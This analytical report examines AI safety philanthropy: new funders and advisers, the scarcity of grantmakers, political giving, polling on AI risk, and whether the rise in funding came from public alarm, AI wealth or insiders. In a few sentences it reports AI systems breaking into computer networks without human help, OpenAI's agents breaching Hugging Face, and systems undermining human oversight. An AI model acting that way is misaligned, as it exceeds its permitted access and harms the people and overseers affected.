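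Lisa Beckers gave two reasons for the new fund: AI safety needs more people, and it needs "more independent capital to support them". The second is a reason for new donors in particular to give, and it explains why someone might take on the work of running a foundation instead of giving the money to Longview.

The table compares the routes.

| Route | Who chooses the grants | Smallest gift | What the donor can refuse |
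|---|---|---|---|
| Longview's advice | The donor, from Longview's recommendations | $1 million a year for the full service | Any recommendation |
| Longview's private funds | Longview's grantmakers | $100,000 | A whole subject, but not a single grant |
| Astralis | Its staff | None listed, but donors must meet its gift policy | Normally nothing, once the money is in |
| Tactical Opportunities Fund | JueYan Zhang | None listed | Normally nothing, once the money is in |
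| Lightcone Commons | The donor, or evaluators the donor picks | About $50,000 a round | Any use of their own money, until the round closes |
| Own foundation | The donor and their staff | Whatever makes the running costs worthwhile | Everything |

### Other newcomers and what persuades them

Beckers is unusual among the new donors because the name, the sum and an explanation are all public. The launch list for Lightcone Commons had two anonymous donors, one giving at least $3 million and the other at least $2 million. The two smallest donors listed, Timothy Telleen-Lawton and Andreas Stuhlmüller, have been part of the same community as Habryka for years. Anton Makiievskyi provided the first $1 million for grantmaking.ai, a scheme housed at Manifund that funded 33 of 581 applications in the summer of 2026. Those grants averaged about $30,000, close to what the Long-Term Future Fund used to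 give individual researchers.

Advisers are more open about the arguments they make to donors. Founders Pledge, which advises entrepreneurs, justifies its AI grants by saying that the risks "are no longer hypothetical". Its main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which can break into computer networks without human help. It also warns of biological weapons and of systems that undermine human oversight, which it expects within a few years.

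This is an easier case to make to a businessperson than the one donors heard in 2017, when the danger was entirely in the future. It starts with something the donor may have read about in the newspaper and that could happen to their own company. But it could also lead them to fund ordinary cybersecurity, which companies and governments already pay for. The case extends to loss of control only if the adviser wants to take it that far.

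### Small donors

Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each. The fund made six grants. The policy grants paid for training people to work in government and for discussions between the United States and China on AI and arms control. The research grants went to groups that test AI systems, study how models could speed up the misuse of biology, or look at AI's wider effects on society.

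All of this came to less than 0.3% of what private funders gave AI safety that year. Longview is now closing the fund. Small donors can still give to the Transformative AI Fund, which hasn't yet published any grants, or choose a project on Manifund's website.

Small gifts can be worth more than their size suggests. An American charity that wants the more favourable legal status of a "public charity" usually has to show that about a third of its support comes from the public. Under the most common version of the test, a single private donor's gifts count toward that third only up to 2% of total support, so a group that relies on one billionaire can fail. A policy group can also more easily deny speaking for a billionaire if it has 2,000 other supporters. The Emerging Challenges Fund published an annual report on its grants, whereas the remaining private funds report only to their donors.

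### Political giving

Small donors have a different advantage in elections. US law capped an individual's gift to a congressional candidate at $3,500 per election in 2025–26, so Moskovitz could give a candidate no more than any other individual could. Charities, including the 501(c)(3) funds that make most AI safety grants, can't support candidates at all.

Large donors therefore use super PACs, which can spend without limit but must disclose their donors and can't coordinate their spending with a candidate. They can also give to 501(c)(4) groups, which may do some election work and keep donors' names private.

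Opponents of strict AI rules organised first. Leading the Future, a super PAC, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million in commitments from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Meta started its own political committees that year. On the other side, two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First to support candidates from both parties who favour safeguards. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's 501(c)(4), Public First Action, which is well under half of Leading the Future's initial commitments.

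The best-known money on both sides comes from companies and investors with a stake in AI. Private donors from outside the industry may also have given a lot, but a 501(c)(4) can keep their names private, and any total based on public filings would leave them out.

A new donor who wants stricter laws also has to consider tax. An American at the top rate who gives $1 million to a charity can save roughly a third of that in tax, but saves nothing by giving the same amount to a 501(c)(4) advocacy group. Lightcone Commons handles grants to both kinds of group and lets donors specify which they will fund. Longview lists American policy advocacy among the underfunded areas its AI team supported in 2025, though charities can do much of this work within the limits on lobbying.

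Donors can also reach voters through the press. Tani (2026), in *AI nonprofit will spend $10 million on journalism*, reports that the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit close to the AI safety movement, will spend $10 million by the end of 2027 on AI coverage by newsrooms and independent reporters. A charity can legally do this with tax-deductible donations. The spending will also give people like Weiss-Blatt, who map such grants and already blame donors for the public's fears, another example to cite.

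### Too few grantmakers

New donors rely on so few advisers partly because few exist. A rough estimate from March 2026 found the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigating and recommending AI safety grants, or 70 to 90 including managers, advisers and people in similar roles. The estimate took about 20 minutes to make, so it deserves little confidence.

The 13 funders in Manifund's table have about 140 staff working on AI safety, counting a share of those in operations and communications. Coefficient Giving alone has 43 people on AI-focused grant teams, so by November the number of grantmakers was probably near the top of the 30–60 range or above it. Even with 100 grantmakers, each would be responsible for about $18 million of the money expected in 2026.

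More than half of the 140 staff work at Coefficient Giving. The three mainstream funders in the table (Schmidt Sciences, the OpenAI Foundation and Beckers's fund) have seven in total, or 5% of the staff, but are expected to supply 15% of the money.

AI safety grantmaking is hard to learn outside the field. Besides approving or rejecting applications, grantmakers identify problems nobody is working on, look for people to start new organisations, and ask applicants to change their plans or raise their budgets. They need to know who in this small field is competent, and most people who know that have worked in it.

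New funders therefore tend to hire from older ones. In 2026 a member of Coefficient's AI governance team left to work on Astralis's grantmaking strategy, and the head of Schmidt Sciences' safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation. Astralis can refuse Anthropic's money and have its own donors, yet still adopt many of Coefficient's views about which groups are good.

The shortage of grantmakers also limits total funding. Coefficient's governance team has turned down or delayed proposals that looked good enough to fund because nobody had time to examine them. At one point it paused its open call so that staff could spend more time seeking out grants. Donors also give more when someone they trust has vetted the recipient. Another competent grantmaker may therefore bring in money as well as help distribute it, although most people who make this argument are grantmakers trying to recruit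 others.

### Expertise or a narrower view?

The best argument for letting these advisers direct newcomers' money is that they have spotted good projects before anyone else would have. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a summer programme that some Stanford students were organising on the side. A foundation that wanted audited accounts and a track record would have turned the students away. The programme became MATS, which trains AI safety researchers. It began with five fellows and no permanent full-time staff. It now takes around 100 fellows at a time, several times a year, and reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security.

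But Coefficient chose the MATS example itself. Nobody outside the organization can say how many similar grants failed, or how many students with equally good ideas never met the right grantmaker.

Critics who have sought this money for political advocacy say that the teams lack ordinary professional discipline. In 2025 they reviewed the staff of five large AI safety funders and found nobody who had worked as a grantmaker at a traditional foundation. They also counted four people with an academic style of thinking for every political advocate, and thought this might explain why research got so much more money than lobbying. The critics have an obvious interest in that conclusion, but donors could check the staff lists themselves.

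They propose a written scoring system as a remedy. In American programmes for homeless people, an applicant might earn up to three points for enrolling clients in health insurance and up to eight for providing as many flats as it promised. Independent judges score whatever can't be counted, and the results are public. A grantmaker could still overrule the score, but would have to explain why in writing.

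AI safety has no obvious equivalent of a flat. A paper on international treaties can be cited without changing anything, and if a catastrophe doesn't happen, no one will know which grant prevented it. A points system would probably also have given the Stanford students a low score. The critics reply that written criteria matter more when grantmakers can't use results to correct their taste, and they seem right. A funder can publish its criteria and its reasons for rejecting an applicant without claiming to measure extinction risk.

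Some mainstream funders rely on open competition. Carnegie Corporation's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) describes a call that drew nearly 500 applications and led to 12 grants worth $5.44 million. This is probably the nuclear consortium that Longview says it helped to launch, in which case an adviser with effective altruist roots can use open calls when its partners do. But traditional foundations also choose grantees without an open call. Humanity AI gave its first $8 million to preselected groups before it opened a call to others.

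An open call takes up a great deal of applicants' time. For every grant the nuclear consortium made, about 40 teams wrote applications that failed. Longview or Astralis can avoid this by approaching one good group directly, but only if they already know of it. The Alignment Project's grants to economists and physicists suggest that there may be many capable people they don't know of.

The advisers differ in their views, too. The 15 evaluators confirmed for Lightcone Commons include Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, who want to halt the development of superintelligence, and others who agree with them that the danger is real but about little else. Zvi Mowshowitz, another evaluator, says in *Introducing Lightcone Commons* that he has also taken part in four of the Survival and Flourishing Fund's processes. Most of the others are also well known on LessWrong. Stuart Buck is a partial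 exception. He spent years at the foundation now called Arnold Ventures, which gives to causes such as criminal justice and better science.

The choice of evaluators can affect where a lot of money goes, so a donor who lets an adviser pick them may be delegating the most important decision. For its 2026 round, the Survival and Flourishing Fund divided its 12 part-time recommenders among Main, Freedom and Fairness tracks. It expected the Freedom track to distribute $2–4 million, but the track ended up with $31.22 million, more than twice as much as the Main track.

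Newcomers who worry about this could bring their own evaluator to Lightcone Commons, such as a retired weapons inspector or a computer scientist with no ties to the older funders, and compare that person's list with the others before paying anything. They wouldn't have to learn the whole field or start a foundation. The standard 2% evaluator's fee on a $1 million budget is $20,000, enough for a few weeks of a specialist's time.

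## Whether public attention brought the money

Most of the new money for AI safety has come through organisations that were already giving before ChatGPT. Public attention could still have caused the growth, if the alarm of 2023 persuaded existing donors to give more or ministers to set up institutes. But the rising value of AI companies could also explain it, as could the work of people whom effective altruist donors had paid for years to raise the subject with officials and other funders.

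### How far public concern moved

Our World in Data notes that most surveys about AI capture opinion at only one point in time. One of the longer series comes from Pew Research Center (2026), which asks American adults whether "the increased use of artificial intelligence (AI) in daily life" makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. In December 2022, about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, 38% were more concerned, nearly the same as the 37% a year earlier, when the wording was slightly different. By August 2023 the figure had risen to 52%, and it has stayed within two points of that through the latest survey, of 3,488 adults, in June 2026.

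Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) shows that adults under 30 are the exception. The share of them who are more concerned than excited about AI kept rising, from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026. They are also the age group with the least money to donate.

Concern about extinction, by contrast, fell and then recovered. In April 2023, YouGov asked 20,810 adults how concerned they were about the possibility that AI would cause "the end of the human race on Earth", and about 46% were very or somewhat concerned (*How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI*, 2023). A smaller YouGov poll in November 2023 found 43%, and by the end of 2024 the figure had dropped to 36%, according to MarketingProfs. YouGov reported 43% in June 2025 and 45% in spring 2026, the latter from a survey of 1,099 adult citizens (YouGov, 2026).

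The smaller polls have margins of error of about four points, so the first and last figures are not meaningfully different, but the dip between them is too large to be sampling error. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) found a similar dip in the share who think AI does more harm than good, from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then back up to 39% in 2026.

The table sets these opinions beside what Coefficient Giving committed to technical safety, security and training, the best consistent funding series since 2024.

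| Year | More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | Concerned about extinction (YouGov) | Coefficient Giving's commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 38% | No figure | No comparable figure |
| 2023 | 52% | 46% in April, 43% in November | No comparable figure |
| 2024 | 51% | 36% | $168 million |
| 2025 | 50% | 37% in March, 43% in June | $351 million |
| 2026 | 52% | 45% in spring | On track to exceed $1 billion |

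Polls from September 2026 gave much higher numbers. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reports that 63% of 2,064 adults surveyed saw at least a moderate risk that advanced AI could destroy humanity. Public First, a London pollster that shares its name with the American campaign group, ran the survey for Politico. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 73% were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

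Those figures come from different questions than YouGov's series, so adding them to the end of it would not be good evidence of a surge. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* is better evidence of a real rise. Between 2023 and September 2026, concern grew from 42% to 61% among liberals and hardly changed among conservatives (from 45% to 44%).

### Which dangers people have in mind

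In YouGov's spring 2026 survey, 18% of respondents were very concerned about AI causing human extinction, compared with 63% about misleading deepfakes, 54% about the erosion of privacy and 45% about AI replacing human jobs. In the same survey, 57% were very concerned about a decline of human oversight in decision-making. This overlaps with what safety researchers call loss of control, though many respondents were probably thinking of decisions made by banks or hospitals.

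The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) asked 1,320 adults that summer how AI would affect various parts of life over the next ten years. Of these, 69% expected a negative effect on privacy and data security, 61% on children's safety online and 58% on jobs.

Worry about jobs has grown while general concern has stayed level. Pew found that 71% expected AI to lead to fewer jobs in 2026, up from 64% two years earlier. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) recorded a rise from 56% to 70% in under a year. But the share of workers concerned about losing their own job or hours to AI stayed at about 35% in YouGov's 2023, 2025 and 2026 polls, so most people seem to expect AI to take other people's jobs rather than their own.

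The extinction figures should also be read with care, because people can be "concerned" about an outcome they consider very unlikely. In early 2026 YouGov asked about technology in general and found 41% concerned that some technology would end the human race. That was slightly lower than the figure for AI alone, when it should have been well above it, since technology in general includes nuclear weapons and engineered viruses. People seem to be reporting general unease more than a considered view of the odds.

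AI also isn't a main voting issue for most people. In *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, Jain (2026) describes a poll of 3,008 registered voters. In that poll, 27% thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their top two issues.

### What each explanation predicts

If public alarm drove the funding, new donors should have appeared soon after 2023, small gifts should have grown, and most of the money should have gone to the things people say they fear.

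If AI wealth drove the growth in giving, donations should have risen with the value of AI companies and come from their founders, staff and investors. People who made their money in other industries would have had no particular reason to give.

If insiders drove the funding, it should have gone to places where people trained or paid by effective altruist donors already worked. Public opinion would have mattered little, and funders without such people on their staff or among their advisers would mostly have funded something else.

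### When the money came, and from whom

The timing doesn't fit the first explanation well. Public concern jumped in 2023 and then levelled off, while private funding grew most in 2025 and 2026. Coefficient's commitments more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, just after fear of extinction reached its lowest recorded level.

A delay could explain some of this. A foundation that took notice of AI in 2023 may have needed two years to hire staff and design a programme, which would fit Schmidt Sciences making its first awards in February 2025. A delay explains less about Coefficient, which already had a donor, staff and grantees when the public became alarmed.

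Some new donors appeared as public attention grew. Jan Beckers set up his foundation in 2023, and a former BlackRock manager started the Tactical Opportunities Fund the same year. But small donations did not rise sharply. Longview is closing its fund for small donors, and the Long-Term Future Fund shrank and then closed. People may have given directly to safety groups instead, and grant databases would mostly not include those gifts, but there is no sign of a large public response.

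National polls also reveal little about potential large donors, who matter most here, because a sample of 1,100 adults contains almost nobody who could give $1 million. If the news of 2023 persuaded 20 very rich people to give, funding could double without any change in the polls. So although the polls can show that attention didn't bring in money through mass giving, it may still have persuaded a few large donors.

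The growth in AI wealth matches the timing of the funding better than public attention does. Investors valued Anthropic at about $61.5 billion in March 2025 and roughly $1.5 trillion at its listing in November 2026. AI safety funding grew fastest in the same period as valuations.

But most of the new fortunes hadn't been spent yet. Anthropic's staff can't give away most of their shares until 2027, and the OpenAI Foundation accounts for only about 13% of expected private funding in 2026. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in Anthropic, is giving about as much through the Survival and Flourishing Fund as he did in 2025. If paper wealth turned quickly into grants, his giving should have been among the first to rise.

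The new wealth did change expectations, since Coefficient sped up its spending partly to prepare organisations for it. Much of the growth in 2026 therefore came from a fortune made at Facebook, spent in anticipation of fortunes made at Anthropic and OpenAI.

Coefficient's other main reason for hurrying, that AI might soon transform the world, doesn't fit any of the three explanations well. Grantmakers who follow AI closely can conclude that it is advancing fast without relying on public opinion or owning shares in AI companies. Progress in AI also raises company valuations and produces alarming news, so it could make all three explanations seem stronger than they are.

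### Where it went

Public attention better explains giving by general-purpose foundations. The Omidyar Network commissioned focus groups before choosing its AI grants in 2023, and Humanity AI's subjects include jobs, one of the public's main worries. Their money seems to have followed public concern, but it went to work on AI and society rather than AI safety.

Humanity AI's funding areas match the public's worries about AI only loosely. In Annenberg's surveys, 40% expected AI to harm education and 43% expected it to harm the creative arts, both subjects of Humanity AI's open call. Much larger shares were worried about privacy and children's safety online. Neither is one of the coalition's five areas, though grants for democracy or education could cover parts of them. The foundations seem to have started from subjects they already knew and then picked the ones that AI affects.

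Government testing matches public opinion more closely than most privately funded safety research does. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% of respondents were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, while 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents doing so. Government institutes address the first concern when they test whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

The insider explanation is best at predicting where the money went. People from the older safety community worked in or advised the British and American institutes, ARIA's Safeguarded AI and Schmidt Sciences' programme, all of which fund or carry out AI safety work in the narrow sense. Humanity AI has no comparable links, and none of its first pooled grants was clearly for such work.

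However, a funder that has already decided to pay for AI safety will hire from the same small community, so insiders may be there because of the money. Their presence is evidence that they helped bring it only if they were involved before the decision. Safeguarded AI meets this condition because David Dalrymple designed the programme himself. Paul Christiano's place on the British taskforce's advisory board is not such evidence, since ministers had promised the £100 million before the board existed.

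AI Forge is a partial counterexample, because it came from an administration whose AI adviser attacked "doomers". Insiders had helped make the programme's topics respectable, but its supporters didn't need to share the insiders' fears.

### Years of work out of public view

Luke Muehlhauser, whose team at Coefficient Giving funds AI governance work, makes the most direct case for crediting insiders. He argues that most concrete progress on the worst risks came from dozens of people who worked for years, mostly out of public view. His examples are the network of AI institutes, the draft European code of practice for general-purpose models, AI companies' own safety policies, American export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and some technical research.

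Muehlhauser also says that a lack of political will is the greatest barrier to reducing the risk, and that people who expect superintelligence to kill everyone should say so loudly and often. But Muehlhauser thinks public argument can achieve only a limited amount while the evidence is unclear and AI failures have killed few people. Muehlhauser's examples are worth checking, because Muehlhauser's team has paid for a good deal of quiet policy work.

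The export controls are the best example of the government acting without public alarm about chatbots. The United States imposed the main ones in October 2022, the month before ChatGPT came out. They are a weaker example of safety work, though, because the government's chief aim was to keep advanced chips from China's military.

The creation of the institutes suggests that public concern made the quiet work politically possible. Effective altruist donors had funded research on AI policy for years before 2023, but no government had created a body to test advanced models. Britain then promised its taskforce within five months of ChatGPT's release and within weeks of the open letter calling for a pause. Insiders had ideas and trained people ready, but it's hard to see why ministers would have acted that spring if AI had not been in the news.

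Muehlhauser and the critics can both be right, since one claim is about who did the work and the other is about why it succeeded when it did. It's less clear that voters supplied the pressure. Few named AI as a top issue even in 2026, so ministers in 2023 were probably responding more to headlines, company bosses and scientists than to voters.

### Slower routes from attention to money

Public attention may also have brought in donors indirectly, by prompting governments to act first. Britain's institute, founded amid the alarm of 2023, later recruited Schmidt Sciences, OpenAI and Microsoft to the Alignment Project. A cautious company or foundation may find it easier to join a government program than to choose safety groups itself. If so, some of the money from 2025 and 2026 was a delayed result of that alarm, although the project is a small part of the total.

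Public attention could have had a larger effect by drawing people into the field. Someone who read about AI risk in 2023 might retrain, join a fellowship in 2024 and apply for a grant in 2025. Existing donors would then give more because they had more good applicants, so funding would rise even without new donors. This is plausible where good proposals are scarcer than money. Muehlhauser has described right-of-centre American policy work this way, saying that millions of dollars were available but the team found few projects it considered good enough.

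ChatGPT's popularity also helped make AI companies valuable. The hundreds of millions of people who used it were interested in AI mostly because they found it useful. Their enthusiasm may lead to more funding for safety research than their fear does, if the people who built these products donate their shares.

### The incidents of 2026

Several security incidents in 2026, including the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, gave the public more concrete reasons to fear AI. In the Politico poll that September, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted to continue it. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worried AI models would act on their own to harm people.

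Nobody asked these exact questions before the incidents, so the answers can't show how much opinion changed. When Quinnipiac repeated a different question in September, 53% of respondents thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. The incidents may have drawn attention to rogue agents without making people much gloomier about AI overall.

Their most likely effect on funding was in Britain, where the October budget gave the AI Security Institute more money and created the National Agentic Security Unit. A finance minister would very probably not have paid for such a unit two years earlier. The institute's extra money is weaker evidence, because the government also had commercial reasons to support the institute.

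Private funding was already rising before the September warnings. Coefficient made a cautious forecast in March and very large commitments in August. Incidents between the two may have added to the urgency, but they weren't among its two main reasons for speeding up.

Advisers such as Founders Pledge begin their pitch to new donors with what real models can already do, and the incidents also support that pitch. Jain's discussion of the voter poll suggests that opinion can shift quickly once a theoretical danger becomes real, and rich people may well react the same way. But no adviser has published figures showing that more rich people got in touch after an incident.

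### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Longview, Founders Pledge and Lightcone Commons probably recorded when each donor first contacted them. They could publish monthly counts without names, split by whether the donor's fortune came from AI. If public attention matters, enquiries from people whose money came from elsewhere should jump after the open letter of March 2023 and the warnings of September 2026. If enquiries rise only when AI companies sell shares, wealth is the better explanation.

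Another good test would be a fall in AI share prices while the public remained worried about AI. If AI wealth brought the money, only donors with AI shares would be expected to cut back. A fall caused by an AI disaster would be much less informative, because the disaster would also increase public fear.

Comparing countries could test the role of insiders. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* suggests that rising concern isn't limited to the United States. If a country with equally worried citizens but no groups funded by effective altruists began paying for research on loss of control, that would count against the insider explanation. In Britain, the advice that ministers received in early 2023 would show who proposed the taskforce and what reasons they gave. Historians may have to wait until the 2040s for the full papers, unless a freedom of information request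 gets them released sooner.

The total for 2027 will be weak evidence of whether public attention brought the money. Anthropic's staff can begin giving large amounts that spring, only months after the most alarming AI news so far, so either could explain a large increase. The date of each donor's first AI safety grant and the source of the money would be far more useful.

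## What the new money means for effective altruist priorities

Effective altruist donors now have to decide how to respond to the new money. Some people advise them to keep expanding AI safety research. Others want them to pay for work the largest funders avoid, to give before Anthropic's staff can, to start organisations and train grantmakers, or to move to other causes. Much of the disagreement is about how much good another dollar does in a field whose private funding has probably more than tripled in a year.

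### The value of another dollar

The simplest way to quantify neglectedness is to assume that total benefit grows with the logarithm of funding, so that every doubling of the budget adds the same benefit. If B is the benefit, F the funding and k a constant, then B = k ln F, and one more dollar adds about k/F, which shrinks as funding grows.

Manifund's table totals $566 million for 2025 and an expected $1,852 million for 2026. The 2025 total is about 31% of the 2026 total, so a dollar added in 2026 would do about 31% as much good as a dollar added in 2025. If nothing else had changed, a donor who thought in 2025 that AI safety was twice as good as the next-best cause should have switched to that cause by now.

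The new money still does a lot of good under this model. On average, each dollar of the $1,286 million increase achieves about 52% as much as the first.

Nobody has measured whether the benefit of AI safety funding grows logarithmically, and the result depends heavily on that assumption. If benefit grew with the square root of funding instead, the value of the next dollar would have fallen only to 55% of its earlier level.

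In January 2025, Ben Todd, a founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours, made two guesses that allow a rough check of the logarithmic model. In *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety right now*, Todd estimated that groups Good Ventures wouldn't fund could reach only about a quarter of the philanthropic money for AI safety. Todd had just helped choose grants for Tallinn's fund, and thought these groups had to be 1.5 to 3 times as good as others to get money from it. Under the logarithmic model, groups that can reach only a quarter of the money should have to be four times as good. Todd's figures therefore imply that returns fall more slowly than the model predicts. Applying them to the growth in funding since 2025 puts the value of the next dollar at 39% to 71% of what it was then.

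Those are one person's guesses about a single grant round. They suggest that 31% is too pessimistic, but even a fall to 71% is large enough to change some donors' minds.

### Coefficient Giving's evidence that returns held up

Coefficient Giving's experience seems to contradict all of these models. Jake Mendel, one of its technical grantmakers, reported in late 2025 that the technical safety team's grants had grown from $40 million in 2024 to over $140 million in 2025. (The chief executive's later letter put the figures at $46 million and $157 million.) Under the logarithmic model, the team's last grant of 2025 would be worth about 29% as much as its last grant of 2024. But Mendel wrote in *Three positive updates I made about technical grantmaking* (2025) that the team thought its impact per dollar had "stayed about the same", for its best grants as well as its marginal ones.

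Both can be true, because the model assumes that a funder makes the best grants first and then moves on to weaker ones. An understaffed team can't do that, since it never sees many of the best opportunities. Coefficient's technical team tripled its staff in the year it tripled its grants, and still had only three people investigating them. If each new person finds more projects, both good and mediocre, spending can triple before the quality drops.

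Grantmakers also improve the projects they fund. The researcher Jason Gross asked Mendel for $10,000 of computing for one experiment. Mendel pushed for something more ambitious over several conversations, and Gross and Rajashree Agrawal received $1 million. They later founded Theorem, which develops ways to prove that software written by AI does what it should. They told Mendel that they would have been very unlikely to aim so high without the grant. One of Mendel's colleagues said that without Mendel the team would have made fewer and worse grants in interpretability and theory, because the colleague knew those areas less well.

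The work may also have become more valuable. According to Coefficient Giving, better AI models made safety experiments more practical in early 2025, and money and people replaced promising lines of research as the main shortage. If transformative AI is also closer than it seemed in 2024, useful results are needed sooner. To offset a fall to 31%, these changes together would have to make a typical project about 3.3 times as valuable as before.

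Mendel's report is weak evidence that they did. It comes from a grantmaker's appeal for job applicants, and most of the 2025 grants were less than a year old, too recent for anyone to know what they had achieved. Nobody outside the grantmaker has seen the ratings behind it. 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety* says people in this field usually judge a grant by rules of thumb, gut feeling, conversations with colleagues and the results of similar grants. 80,000 Hours gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, so it has no obvious reason to be harsh about grantmakers. A team that judges its 2025 grants by these methods could easily miss a decline of a third.

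Some evidence from inside the same organisation also counts against Mendel. When it was still called Open Philanthropy, its technical grantmakers tried to find out what they were missing, and Peter Favaloro wrote that they were somewhat surprised by how few excellent projects were ready to fund. This fits Mendel's view that grantmakers have to help create good projects, but it makes it less likely that many good projects were already waiting for more staff.

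Even if Mendel is right, the finding is about money and staff growing together, so an outside donor can't conclude from it that money alone would do as much good as in 2024. If grantmakers' time is the scarce resource, another $10 million for Coefficient Giving might do little for a year, while another good grantmaker could do a lot.

### Which money replaces which

The calculation also treats all AI safety funding as one total, though most new funders pay for only part of the field. Suppose donors spend $100 million on testing models and $10 million on advocacy, and the next dollar does equal good in either. A government then adds $100 million for testing. On the logarithmic model, this halves the value of the next dollar for testing but doesn't change the value of the next dollar for advocacy.

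The donors should move about $9 million from testing to advocacy, which nearly doubles the advocacy budget and makes the two equally valuable again. The government has crowded out some private money for testing, but this is good because the private money has gone where the government's couldn't. It would be bad if the donors instead concluded that AI safety was no longer neglected and gave the $9 million to something else.

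Britain's extra £120 million for the AI Security Institute works much like the government money in this example. Ministries are unlikely to pay a group to lobby ministers for stricter laws, so nonprofits that do this need private donors as much as they did before the October budget.

Government testing also isn't a perfect substitute for independent testing. The institute depends on the cooperation of companies and the goodwill of ministers, while an outside tester can criticise companies and ministers alike. Donors therefore have a reason to keep funding some tests that governments already run, though probably fewer than before.

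New money can also attract more money. Many of Coefficient Giving's grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from Good Ventures. If a group caps that share at half, each dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept one more from Good Ventures. Small donors can also attract larger ones by finding a new organisation early, which Todd compares to angel investing, and referring it to Coefficient once it has results.

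There is little direct evidence on how existing AI safety donors react to each other. When Moskovitz joined the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2026 round, Tallinn's giving stayed about level, so Moskovitz's money came on top of Tallinn's. But nobody knows how much Tallinn would have given if Moskovitz hadn't joined.

### What Good Ventures stopped funding

The gaps left by Good Ventures were an obvious place to start for donors who wanted to fund work that others wouldn't. In 2024 it withdrew from several areas that together made up less than 5% of its annual giving. Moskovitz explained that some grants took energy to understand and defend, and that this energy was limited even if there was enough money, so the withdrawal didn't necessarily mean that Good Ventures thought the work was bad.

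Todd listed the areas of AI safety and related work that were short of money because of this decision and other limits. The table compares that list with the situation in late 2026.

| Area | Good Ventures' position in January 2025 | Who pays now |
|---|---|---|
| Republican-leaning think tanks | Had stopped funding many | Good Ventures again in some cases, and other donors on Coefficient Giving's advice |
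| Digital minds (whether AI systems could have morally important experiences) | Had stopped | Good Ventures is open to it again; Longview and Macroscopic also fund it |
| The rationality community, including LessWrong and MIRI | Had stopped | Mostly Tallinn's fund and individual donors |
| Outreach to high-school students | Had stopped | No clear replacement |
| Think tanks outside the United States | Many not funded, or not fully | Astralis and the GTR fund, among others |
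| Technical safety nonprofits | Probably underfunded | Coefficient Giving, on a much larger scale |
| Political campaigns | Not allowed, as a foundation | Individuals, companies and 501(c)(4) groups |
| Agent foundations (mathematical theory of how ideal agents reason and act) | Mostly below its standard | A few independent grantmakers and donors |

In October 2025 Good Ventures said it was open to funding work on digital minds again and would consider a wider range of right-of-centre AI policy work, case by case. Muehlhauser had already disputed the claim that Good Ventures avoided anything slightly to the right, saying in *lukeprog's quick takes* that the boundaries were fuzzy and might move. Longview has a private Digital Sentience Fund, and Manifund lists AI welfare as one of Macroscopic's three main interests within AI safety.

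Todd's list of suggested recipients is now partly out of date. It included the testing groups METR and Apollo Research, the training programme MATS and the Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, among others. Coefficient Giving funded most of them in the year to spring 2026. Todd also expected new donors to arrive and mentioned the Navigation Fund, whose promised money has not visibly arrived.

Other funding gaps remain. Michael Dickens, who publishes research on where to donate, wrote in 2026 that Lightcone and several other groups that campaign about extinction were still short of money, with MIRI a possible exception. It is harder to say whether work on agent foundations is underfunded, because its supporters and Coefficient Giving disagree about what would help. One critic who had spoken with Coefficient's staff concluded that they could fund such research but mostly lacked the technical understanding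 to see why it might matter.

Supporters of theoretical work think we may learn little from today's experiments about systems much smarter than people. *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, by an independent grantmaker, therefore favours technical work ambitious enough to apply even to strongly superintelligent systems. A sceptic can reply that theorists have had years to produce methods developers can use, and that experiments at least give results someone can check. Donors can't settle this by pointing to how little money theory receives, because bad ideas also receive little funding.

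### Can outside donors really do two to five times as well?

*AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) claims that Coefficient Giving, which published it, can typically point outside donors to grants that are two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' own marginal grants in AI safety. It gives four reasons, some of which support the claim much better than others.

The first reason is that Good Ventures turns down some outstanding opportunities, such as certain conservative policy groups. This is a good reason because a donor without Good Ventures' limits can fund the best of the opportunities it turns down. The reason became somewhat weaker when Good Ventures loosened its limits that same month.

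Second, policy groups need donors who suit their politics and country, and many grantees want to depend less on Good Ventures. Coefficient says that a dollar from elsewhere can unlock about one dollar from Good Ventures. Good Ventures would probably have spent its dollar on something else, though, so the outside dollar probably doesn't have twice the effect.

Suppose a dollar at the chosen group does v times as much good as Good Ventures' marginal grant. The outside donor's dollar and the matching dollar are each worth v, but the field loses a marginal grant worth 1, so the total is 2v − 1. If the chosen group is no better than the marginal one, v is 1 and the match adds nothing. The total is 2 if v is 1.5, and 5 if v is 3.

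Those values of v match Todd's estimate of how much higher the bar was for groups without access to Good Ventures. The match is probably a coincidence, but it shows that Coefficient's claim is plausible if outside donors choose groups that are well above the margin and need a second funder. For a group that doesn't need one, the multiplier is v.

Coefficient's third reason is that other funders can correct its blind spots. It admits that it was slow to expand technical grants and is glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already making some. This is a good argument for independent funders, but it can't support a claim about Coefficient's own recommendations, because Coefficient can't recommend grants it has overlooked.

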